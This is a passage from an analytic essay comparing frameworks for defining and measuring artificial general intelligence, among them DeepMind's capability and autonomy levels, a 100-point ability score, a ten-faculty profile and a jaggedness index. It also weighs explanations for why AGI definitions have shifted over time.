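| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
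| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL·E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None |

The 50th percentile is the median, so a Competent system does at least as well as half of the adults with the relevant skill. Level 4 was first called "Virtuoso" and later renamed. A general system at Level 5 would be an artificial superintelligence, which might also do things no human can, such as communicating with animals.

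Level 0 doesn't really belong on this scale. It includes calculators, even though a calculator beats every human at long division and the chess program Stockfish is at the top level. The authors evidently don't count a calculator as AI, but its performance can't be the reason, and under their first principle testers should ignore how a system works.

A bigger limitation is that the framework has only two columns. A system that handles all office work is much broader than one that handles only legal work, but a tester can only call each one narrow or general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the framework in 2025 for treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five levels of generality for AI agents.

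### Rating one uneven system

To reach a level of AGI, a system has to perform at that level on "most" cognitive tasks, and it may do better on some. Suppose a tester has compared an AI assistant with skilled people on ten tasks.

| Task | Comparison group | Percentile | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug in a program | Programmers | 99 | Exceptional |
| Prove a theorem | Mathematicians | 95 | Expert |
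| Translate a Japanese letter | Translators | 92 | Expert |
| Summarise a report | Office managers | 90 | Expert |
| Draft a lease | Property lawyers | 70 | Competent |
| Calm an angry customer | Call-centre staff | 60 | Competent |
| Plan a week's deliveries | Dispatchers | 52 | Competent |
| Read a building plan | Builders | 30 | Emerging |
| Know when to ask for help | Experienced clerks | 25 | Emerging |
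| Learn a new job over a month | Experienced clerks | 10 | Emerging |

The tester starts with the highest level and works down. The assistant is Superhuman at none of the tasks, Exceptional at one, at least Expert at four, and at least Competent at seven. If "most" means more than half, the assistant is a Competent AGI.

That verdict depends partly on the share of tasks required. Morris and colleagues expect it to be very high, though they hesitate to set a figure such as 90 per cent. At 90 per cent, seven tasks out of ten wouldn't be enough, and the assistant would be only an Emerging AGI.

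The choice of tasks matters just as much. If the test included four more visual tasks that the assistant does as badly as reading plans, its score would be seven out of fourteen, which is no longer "most". "Levels of AGI" also leaves open whether some tasks should be compulsory. Its description of a general system includes learning new skills, so a strict tester could refuse the assistant a Competent rating for failing the last task alone.

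The comparison group can also change the result. Against dispatchers with ten years' experience, the assistant might fall from the 52nd percentile to the 40th and drop to six tasks out of ten. Morris and colleagues had trouble keeping to the right group when they rated DALL·E 2 as Expert. They justified the rating by saying its pictures are better than most people can draw, but Expert is supposed to mean better than 90 per cent of people who *can* draw.

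In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a later Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) write that the "floor" of a system's general capability determines its level of AGI, which seems to be a stricter rule. Taken literally, it makes the assistant Emerging, because its worst results are at that level. They cite the 2023 framework for this rule, so they may not have meant to change anything, but an uneven system can get very different ratings depending on whether it is rated by its worst results or by the majority of them.

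### Ratings for LLMs and for other definitions

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that leading LLMs were Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs, but still Emerging at most, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated the LLMs as Emerging AGI overall. This rating was an estimate, because they had no standard set of tasks for testing the LLMs.

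*Levels of AGI* also listed LLMs under Competent *Narrow* AI for the tasks they did well, which has caused some confusion. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the framework rated current systems as competent narrow AI and not as any level of genuine AGI. In fact, *Levels of AGI* gave them the lowest level of AGI, so by its terms ChatGPT was already a kind of AGI in 2023.

Legg and Allan Dafoe, who both worked on the framework, have since helped to write *From AGI to ASI*, which uses "AGI" to mean Competent AGI. A revised version, which mentions the hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, describes current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". It doesn't assign them a level, but that description implies that they are still Emerging. It also describes Competent AGI as matching the median human, whereas the 2023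 paper required it to match the median *skilled* adult, a much higher standard for a task such as translation.

The 2023 rating listed mathematics and factual accuracy as examples of weaknesses. The best models of 2026 have clearly overcome the first but not the second. Whether they are now Competent AGIs therefore depends largely on what share of tasks counts as "most", which the framework doesn't specify.

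The levels are better at showing why people disagree about AGI. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Emerging, those of Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman at Competent, and OpenAI's at Exceptional. Norvig could therefore call a model AGI and Legg could deny it, even if they agreed on what it can do.

Some of these placements are doubtful. Competent seems too low for Suleyman's test, which most skilled adults would fail. Shanahan's definition concerns what a system can learn, but the percentiles measure only its present skills. The paper places OpenAI's definition, which is about replacing human labour, one level above Expert, yet it predicts economic disruption and job losses at the Expert level.

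### Why autonomy has its own scale

OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from capability, because people can choose how much freedom to give a capable machine. Their six levels of autonomy run from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an agent that acts by itself.

Greater ability makes more autonomy practical but doesn't require it. Even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, someone learning to drive may need a car that can't. Each level of autonomy also brings different risks. People who use AI as a tool may lose skills they no longer practise, while a fully autonomous agent might pursue the wrong goal without supervision. A single scale would not distinguish a very capable system that waits for instructions from an equally capable one that acts on its own.

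### A score out of 100

Morris and colleagues deliberately didn't propose a benchmark. They thought people from many organisations and academic fields should help design one, and that testers should keep adding new tasks to it. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues tried to provide a way to measure AGI in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which has 33 authors, including Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They define AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of "a well-educated adult".

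The list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which grew out of more than a century of psychological testing. Psychologists gave people many different tests and used a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group suggests an underlying ability. Most major clinical intelligence tests now follow the theory to some extent.

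Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten abilities and made each worth 10 points, so that no single ability would dominate. A system that scores 100 per cent is an AGI.

| Ability | One of the tests | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
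| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from earlier | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
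| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The score rose by 30 points in about two years, from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5 in 2025. Twelve of those points came from tests that involve images or sound, which the GPT-4 model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested couldn't handle. Most of the rest came from reasoning and mathematics. The project's website also shows the GPT-4 and GPT-5 scores, but they are now a poor guide to the best models. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on a test of working out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong", whereas Astra has since worked out the rules of whole games.

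The framework describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, and anyone may grade a system with the best tests available. This makes it harder for developers to prepare for the exact questions. But two careful graders could give the same model different scores, so a difference of a few points doesn't mean much.

No one can convert the score into one of DeepMind's levels either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares the levels, this score and Chollet's measure of learning efficiency, and concludes that they are "three quantities" rather than three estimates of the same one.

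### The zero for memory

Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The tests check, for instance, whether a system remembers the ending of a user's novel from the day before, or keeps applying a format the user explained earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues call this deficit perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI, since a system with "amnesia" has to relearn the context each time.

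Developers can work around the problem by putting a great deal of earlier material into the prompt or letting the model search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and don't accept them as a substitute for memory.

That seems partly right. They argue that long prompts are expensive and fail for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. This is a claim about what the system can do, and a tester could check it. But if a chatbot used a good filing system to remember everything an assistant should, refusing to count this as memory would be a process criterion. The zero for memory therefore depends partly on whether the tester is examining the model alone or the whole product.

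### Can an average hide a disabling gap?

A system with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90 per cent, but it might be unable to learn a job. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes this objection to the equal weights. In his example, a system that scores 90 per cent for speed and nothing for memory storage still gets 9 points towards AGI for its speed, though it's doubtful that anything unable to retain new information is generally intelligent.

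Hendrycks and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They wrote that a system with a score of 90 per cent and no memory storage would be "functionally impaired", and they recommended publishing all ten scores with the total. They also accepted that other weights would be reasonable. Leaving out speed and counting the other nine abilities equally would raise GPT-5's score to 60 per cent. Making memory storage worth 30 points and dividing the remaining 70 equally among the other nine abilities would lower it to 44 per cent.

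They also compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest part, but in a sum, a strong part makes up for a weak one. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, comes closer to the engine. But it would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero, because each has a score of zero, and so hide all the progress between them. If GPT-5 then gained a single point for memory, its geometric mean would jump from 0 to about 49 per cent, while its ordinary average would rise from 57 to 58. Neither number is a good summary, which supports the authors' advice to look at all ten scores.

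Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new memories after his operation, would have lost at most 10 of the 100 points. That small loss fits the common view that he was still intelligent, but it greatly understates how much help he needed in daily life. An average could therefore measure a system's intelligence fairly without reliably showing whether anyone could employ it.

### Who is well-educated?

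Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring abilities that well-educated people often have, not the combined knowledge of all such people. But their questions set a higher standard. They cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council, the Congress of Vienna and contrapposto, a pose in Greek sculpture. Many people with a degree could answer one or two of these, but few could answer them all.

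The paper acknowledges this. A score of 100 per cent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area tested, not simply someone who has been to college. The paper also notes that its examples are in English and reflect a particular culture. An excellent engineer from Jakarta might lose points on American history, but it would be odd to conclude that she fell short of general intelligence.

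The definition only requires a system to match a well-educated adult, but a full score requires it to outperform almost all well-educated adults. A system that scores 85 per cent might therefore already match a typical one. Someone would have to give well-educated adults the same tests to find out.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues criticised earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including this one, for covering too little of human cognition and for lacking "robust comparisons to human performance". Their own framework has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, such as planning and resisting a habitual response. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

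Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of the ten and would measure it separately, because a machine's speed depends partly on its hardware and network connection. This is better than making speed a tenth of the total, since a faster chip would then raise the same model's AGI score.

Their procedure has three stages:

1. Give the system many tasks for each faculty, keep the questions private, and have an independent group check both the tasks and the results.
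2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score, so high percentiles can't offset a low one. A system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many real situations.

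Few people are above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities tend to go together, which makes it more common, but even if every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5 and followed the usual bell curve, the share would be only one in eleven. A machine that met this standard would therefore have a range of abilities that few people have, as would one that passed MIRI's vocational exams.

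Nobody can yet apply the framework fully. Burnell and colleagues think existing tests are inadequate, and the profiles they published are of three hypothetical systems. When Google announced the framework, the researchers offered $200,000 in prizes for the public to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

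### Do human abilities suit machines?

Factor analysis can find only abilities on which people differ. Nearly every adult knows that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a sofa, so a question about this wouldn't help an intelligence test distinguish between adults, but a machine might get it wrong. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated several AI systems' abilities in eight areas. Knowing that hidden objects still exist was among their weakest, along with planning, while factual knowledge and language were among their strongest. A list of abilities based on differences between people could therefore miss some of the things that machines most need to learn.

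A test can also measure different things in people and machines. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for holding text in working memory, yet GPT-5 was much better at reading long documents. Hendrycks and colleagues gave credit for that difference under reading rather than working memory. Morris and colleagues had warned in 2023 that researchers would need to check whether psychologists' tests suited computers before relying on them.

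Burnell and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They think some human faculties probably won't matter for machines, and machines will probably have others that people lack. LLMs, for example, take in text directly, while people have to see it, hear it or feel it as braille. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. They call their framework a starting point and say that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to real work.

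They also prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together. But if a system can search the internet, a history quiz tests its ability to search rather than its memory.

### Measuring unevenness

Researchers call a system "jagged" when it is excellent at some hard tasks and poor at some easy ones. Morris and colleagues measure this in their 2026 paper. For each task, they take the difference between the model's score and the human average, then divide it by the standard deviation of people's scores, a measure of how widely those scores vary. They cap the result at 3 in either direction so that one very large strength can't dominate the index. The "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of these capped results across all the tasks.

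They illustrate the method with a mathematics competition and Chollet's original grid puzzles.

| Model | Mathematics | Grid puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | –1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both and less uneven, mainly because it caught up on the puzzles. The index measures only unevenness, so a system that did equally badly at everything would get the best possible score of zero.

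Two tasks are far too few for a real profile, as the authors say. The example also shows how much the comparison group matters. The mathematics competitors were experts, while the puzzle-solvers weren't. Against ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score would probably have reached the cap of 3, raising its index from 1.50 to about 2. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the whole idea depends on comparison with people. Humans are uneven too, and a machine counts as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern.

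Morris and colleagues expect the unevenness to last, but allow that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to overcome its weaknesses. Mineault and Griffiths (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, think the unevenness comes from gaps in the training data. Some brain functions shape what people do but are hard to infer from their behavior, so a model that learns only from the results picks them up poorly. They propose training models on data about how people think as well. That may help with planning, where the finished plan doesn't show the alternatives that somebody considered and rejected. Gaps in the data are a less convincing explanation for the zero in memory storage than the simpler one, that developers usually fix a model's parameters before they release it.

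## Why the definitions changed: rival explanations

Definitions of general AI may have kept changing for four main reasons. Sceptics may have made their definitions stricter whenever a machine met them. Researchers may have used definitions to set their own group apart. Companies and regulators may have needed something to aim at, sell or measure. Or people may have had little reason to care about the details until AI came close to general intelligence. All four explanations can be partly true, but they explain different changes.

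### Raising the bar

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described an "odd paradox". Once a program can do something that people thought required intelligence, they stop counting it as intelligence, which leaves AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. People now call this the AI effect. Reading printed text, for example, was once an AI problem and is now a feature of office scanners.

Chess is the usual example. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it would rather discuss poetry. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could not hold a conversation. By then Hofstadter had decided that chess takes less thought than he had believed. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, he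 has also argued that people redefine real intelligence after each advance to keep humans distinct.

Changing a criterion can be legitimate, though. Suppose an employer treats a careful cover letter as a sign of a careful worker. Once applicants can get a chatbot to write one, the letter is much weaker evidence of their care, and the employer can reasonably stop relying on it. Similarly, playing chess well stopped being a good sign of general intelligence once Deep Blue, which had no general intelligence, could do it.

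A new criterion is more suspicious if nobody proposed it until a machine had met the old one, or if the critic can't name anything the machine still fails to do. Someone who accepted Turing's test until 2025 and then required consciousness would face both objections. Marcus's demand for reliability faces neither, because he made it in 2022 and anyone can check whether a bookkeeping program invents invoices.

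In 2023, Marcus and Davis and their opponents, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, accused each other of changing the standard for AGI. Marcus and Davis had the better case, since several published definitions already required more than that year's LLMs could do. But the field had never agreed on a standard, so each side could judge the change against a different earlier definition.

The AI effect can't explain most of the changes, because they came before LLMs could reliably pass a three-party Turing test, which happened in 2025. Searle published his objection in 1980, Gubrud his definition in 1997, Nilsson his employment test in 2005, and OpenAI its charter in 2018. Some changes also made the definitions easier to meet, as when physical tasks dropped out of common definitions. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between people and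 machines to keep them apart, whereas the leading AI companies are now trying to collapse it.

### A banner for outsiders

Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, when AI was out of favour, people thought anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was "a nutcase". According to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, he wanted the term AGI partly to organise a new movement.

People outside the movement could find the name insulting. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that "AGI" was "a pejorative". In her view, the term arbitrarily divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time on narrow problems. She points out that some of the narrow work later helped advance AI. The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's LLMs, is an example. The Google researchers who introduced it in 2017 tested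 it mainly on translation.

This explains the name AGI and the emphasis on its contrast with narrow AI, but not the content of the definitions. Goertzel's definition required autonomy and self-understanding and Legg's didn't, although the two men belonged to the same small circle. Either definition would have set the group apart from people who built chess programs.

### Something to sell, sign or regulate

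In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the financial interests of the people trying to build it, or the beliefs of their followers. They think the term inspires the awe that "AI" did before marketers overused it, and lets executives promise that a program which predicts words will soon cure diseases or solve climate change. They say these promises also shape policy, and give as examples Stargate, a huge project to build data centres, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed.

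There is a fair amount of evidence that companies benefit from the term "AGI". Sullivan (2025), a technology journalist, writes that they have used their "quest" for AGI to win investment and charm policymakers. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) says that a company's definition tends to become entangled with what its own model does best. Fortune (2026) reports that when Jensen Huang first declared AGI achieved, the billion-dollar standard he used came from his interviewer, the podcaster Lex Fridman.

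But Turing, Searle and Nilsson had no AGI to sell, so the commercial explanation works mainly for the years since OpenAI's charter. The companies don't always defend the term. In August 2025, when an interviewer asked whether GPT-5 had brought AGI closer, Sam Altman called it "not a super useful term" and complained that people defined it differently (Newsio, 2025). This counts against the view that vagueness simply helps OpenAI, though a company may find it convenient to play down a target it hasn't reached.

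Commerce has also made some definitions more precise. A vague promise may help to raise money, but a contract needs a condition both sides can check. That is presumably why OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly chose $100 billion in profits as their measure of AGI. Hanna and Bender themselves call that measure much better defined than the others.

Their argument is strongest as a warning about motives. A drug company profits when doctors diagnose a disease, but that doesn't show the disease is imaginary. Their description of chatbots as good only at predicting words is out of date, since LLMs can now write large programs and prove theorems.

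Regulators also need definitions, but the ones they write aren't always good. Weitzel (2025), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, examined 100 legal definitions of AI (not AGI) from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would count a sundial as AI, and another third didn't define AI at all. In 2020 Krafft, Young and colleagues found that AI researchers preferred definitions based on what a system does technically, while policy documents tended to compare machines with human thought and behaviour. The European Union's AI Act avoids that comparison by regulating "general-purpose" models, with extra duties for those whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Anyone with the training records can check that number, but it doesn't measure what a model can do.

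### Driving towards the Bay Area

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the approach to AGI with driving towards the Bay Area, the California region that includes San Francisco and San Jose. A driver leaving New York can simply head for "the Bay Area", because the roughly 50 miles between the two cities are less than 2 per cent of the journey. By Sacramento, that distance is more than half of what remains to San Francisco, so the driver needs to know which city to head for.

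Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, makes a similar argument. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, and the term was a useful way to refer to them while all AI was narrow. People could also assume that AI would progress smoothly, perhaps from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, and would meet all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, AI's abilities turned out to be uneven. Because today's systems meet some definitions and not others, Toner concludes that people should stop using the term.

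This explains why the arguments became much more detailed after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Google DeepMind's levels, the score out of 100 and the ten faculties all date from 2023 or later and describe systems that are partway to AGI. It doesn't explain the earlier definitions, since Legg and Hutter published the most exact one in 2007, when no machine was close to meeting it. The choice of definition could also matter while AGI was still far off, as the gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations in Grace's 2016 survey showed.

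### What researchers say they mean

Very little data exists that could decide between these explanations. The closest is a survey of what researchers mean by "intelligence", not AGI. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) collected 303 complete responses for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, most of them from academics in Europe and North America. They recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents ticked the criteria that mattered to their own idea of intelligence, then the ones they thought current LLM-based systems lacked.

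| Criterion | Important for intelligence | Lacking in LLM-based systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Acquiring knowledge | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Achieving goals | 55% | 32% |
| Interacting with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Having a body | 23% | 53% |

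Only 29 per cent agreed that current LLM-based systems were intelligent. When respondents could tick any number of animals and machines from a list, the systems ranked between ants and amoebas. Those opinions are about the models of two years ago, and some of the answers look careless, since 47 per cent didn't tick "a body" when asked what systems like ChatGPT lack.

The survey also provides some evidence against the idea that groups define intelligence differently. Højer and colleagues found almost no significant differences in the chosen criteria between fields, occupations or career stages, and none between people with different research goals. But respondents who wanted to build intelligent systems were more likely to say that LLMs were already intelligent. Respondents apparently shared the criteria but disagreed about whether machines met them. However, two people who both ticked "reasoning"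 may disagree about how much reasoning is enough, and definitions of AGI differ most in how much of an ability they require.

Surveys about AGI itself have mostly left the word undefined or supplied a definition, and neither approach shows what respondents mean by it. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 responses from mid-2024. They found that 51 per cent of AI researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24 per cent disagreed and the rest did neither. They deliberately gave no definition, so a person who had Legg's minimal AGI in mind and another thinking of a conscious machine could give the same answer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) defined AGI for its respondents as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which makes their answers easier to compare.

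Counting papers doesn't help much either. *Forecasting Artificial General Intelligence for Sustainable Development Goals* (2025) found 2,545 papers since 2015 with "AGI" or a related term, such as "strong AI", "human-level AI" or "superintelligence", in the title or abstract. The total combines these terms and doesn't show what the writers meant by them.

No study seems to have tracked researchers' definitions of AGI over time. Researchers could sample papers from each year, hide the dates, and have readers record each paper's criteria. Criteria should disappear soon after machines meet them if the AI effect is the main cause of the changes, while definitions should change around the time of investments and contracts if the main cause is money.

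### Is any intelligence general?

Some critics think every definition will fail because general intelligence doesn't exist. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that intelligence means nothing without a frame of reference. He thought people's intelligence develops from having a body with needs and growing up among other people, and that a machine's intelligence would always be alien to ours because it would face different problems.

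According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in December 2025 that people seem general to themselves but that this is "simply an illusion". He supported this with a calculation. Suppose a task is a rule that assigns yes or no to each pattern of on-or-off signals. Three signals can form 2^3, or 8, patterns, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible tasks. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, which allows 2^(2^1,000,000) tasks. A brain with 10^14 connections, each storing 32 bits, has at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) possible settings, so it could learn only a vanishingly small share of those tasks.

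Demis Hassabis called LeCun "just plain incorrect" and said he had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis has the stronger argument, because nearly all the tasks in LeCun's count are arbitrary lists of yes-or-no answers with no pattern to learn, and no serious definition of AGI requires them.

LeCun and his co-authors make a more practical argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. A system that concentrates on one kind of task can usually improve more than one that spends some of its capacity on unrelated tasks. They would replace AGI with AI that can learn to outdo people at any important task that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. This may be a better goal for engineers, but it doesn't avoid the problem of definition, because somebody still has to decide which tasks are important.

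The psychologist Alison Gopnik also says that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural". She told Scientific American that abilities can conflict. Young children learn quickly and flexibly because their minds are changing so fast, but this also makes them poor long-term planners. That is a good reason to doubt that one mind could be the best at everything. But people reasonably call decathletes all-round athletes even though none would win the Olympic 1,500 metres. Most definitions of AGI need only that looser sense of "general", provided they name the tasks and the comparison group. Naming them also supplies the frame of reference Weizenbaum wanted.

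### The values inside a definition

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, object that no definition of AGI can be neutral. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that when people call something intelligent, they both describe it and judge it to be good. OpenAI's charter prioritizes paid work, and Wozniak's coffee test gives weight to physical skill. Morris and colleagues wanted to provide a common language for comparing systems, but they left out physical tasks and asked for tests of things people value beyond money. *Unsocial Intelligence* counts both choices as value judgments.

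In their 2025 paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop treating AGI as the field's main goal and instead pursue many specific goals, chosen with help from more disciplines and communities. One of their reasons is the "illusion of consensus", in which people seem to agree because they use the same familiar word, even though they want different things. Another is "generality debt", which builds up when developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. A hospital that buys a general chatbot, for instance, still has to decide whether it should advise patients, write up notes or do neither.

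Definitions do contain values, but people use such definitions all the time. American cardiologists lowered their threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80 in 2017, while European guidelines kept the higher one for diagnosis. Measurement alone could not settle which was right, because the choice depends partly on how one weighs strokes against the costs and side effects of treatment. Doctors can still use either threshold as long as they say which one.

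The 2025 paper also suggests that if the field does need a single goal, that goal should be "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is a more humane goal than AGI, but people would disagree even more about whether anyone had achieved it.

### When a rough definition is enough

METR's *AGI*, a policy brief from an organisation that tests AI systems, describes AGI as AI that would match or exceed people at the vast majority of cognitive tasks, and notes that definitions vary. This description is too loose for a contract, but it may be precise enough for planning. A government that expects such a system within ten years has reason to review its unemployment insurance, whether "the vast majority" means 80 or 95 per cent of tasks.

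A rough standard can also give a clear answer when a system falls well short of it. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd considers a definition on which employers would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job. He says this is clearly not the case yet, and readers can agree without settling what "almost" means.

The main benefit for forecasters is that they can tell whether they disagree about what will happen or only about what a term means. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* therefore separates human-level ability from AI that transforms society, and notes which of the two a forecasting model is about.

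The newsletter AI Snake Oil argued in 2025 that AGI isn't a milestone, and that a company's announcement of it would have no implications for businesses or policymakers. That claim was too strong at the time, because such an announcement could have changed Microsoft's rights under its agreement with OpenAI. The claim is closer to the truth now, because those terms are gone and a system's effects on jobs or security don't depend on what its developer calls it.

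Laws and safety plans usually need something more specific than "AGI". If a law applied only to "AGI", a developer could argue for years that its model didn't qualify. Toner suggests naming the particular change people worry about, such as AI that does all AI research by itself, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its electricity and chips. Those two are fairly easy to recognise, but another of her suggestions, AI "as adaptable as humans", would again raise the questions of which humans and which tasks.
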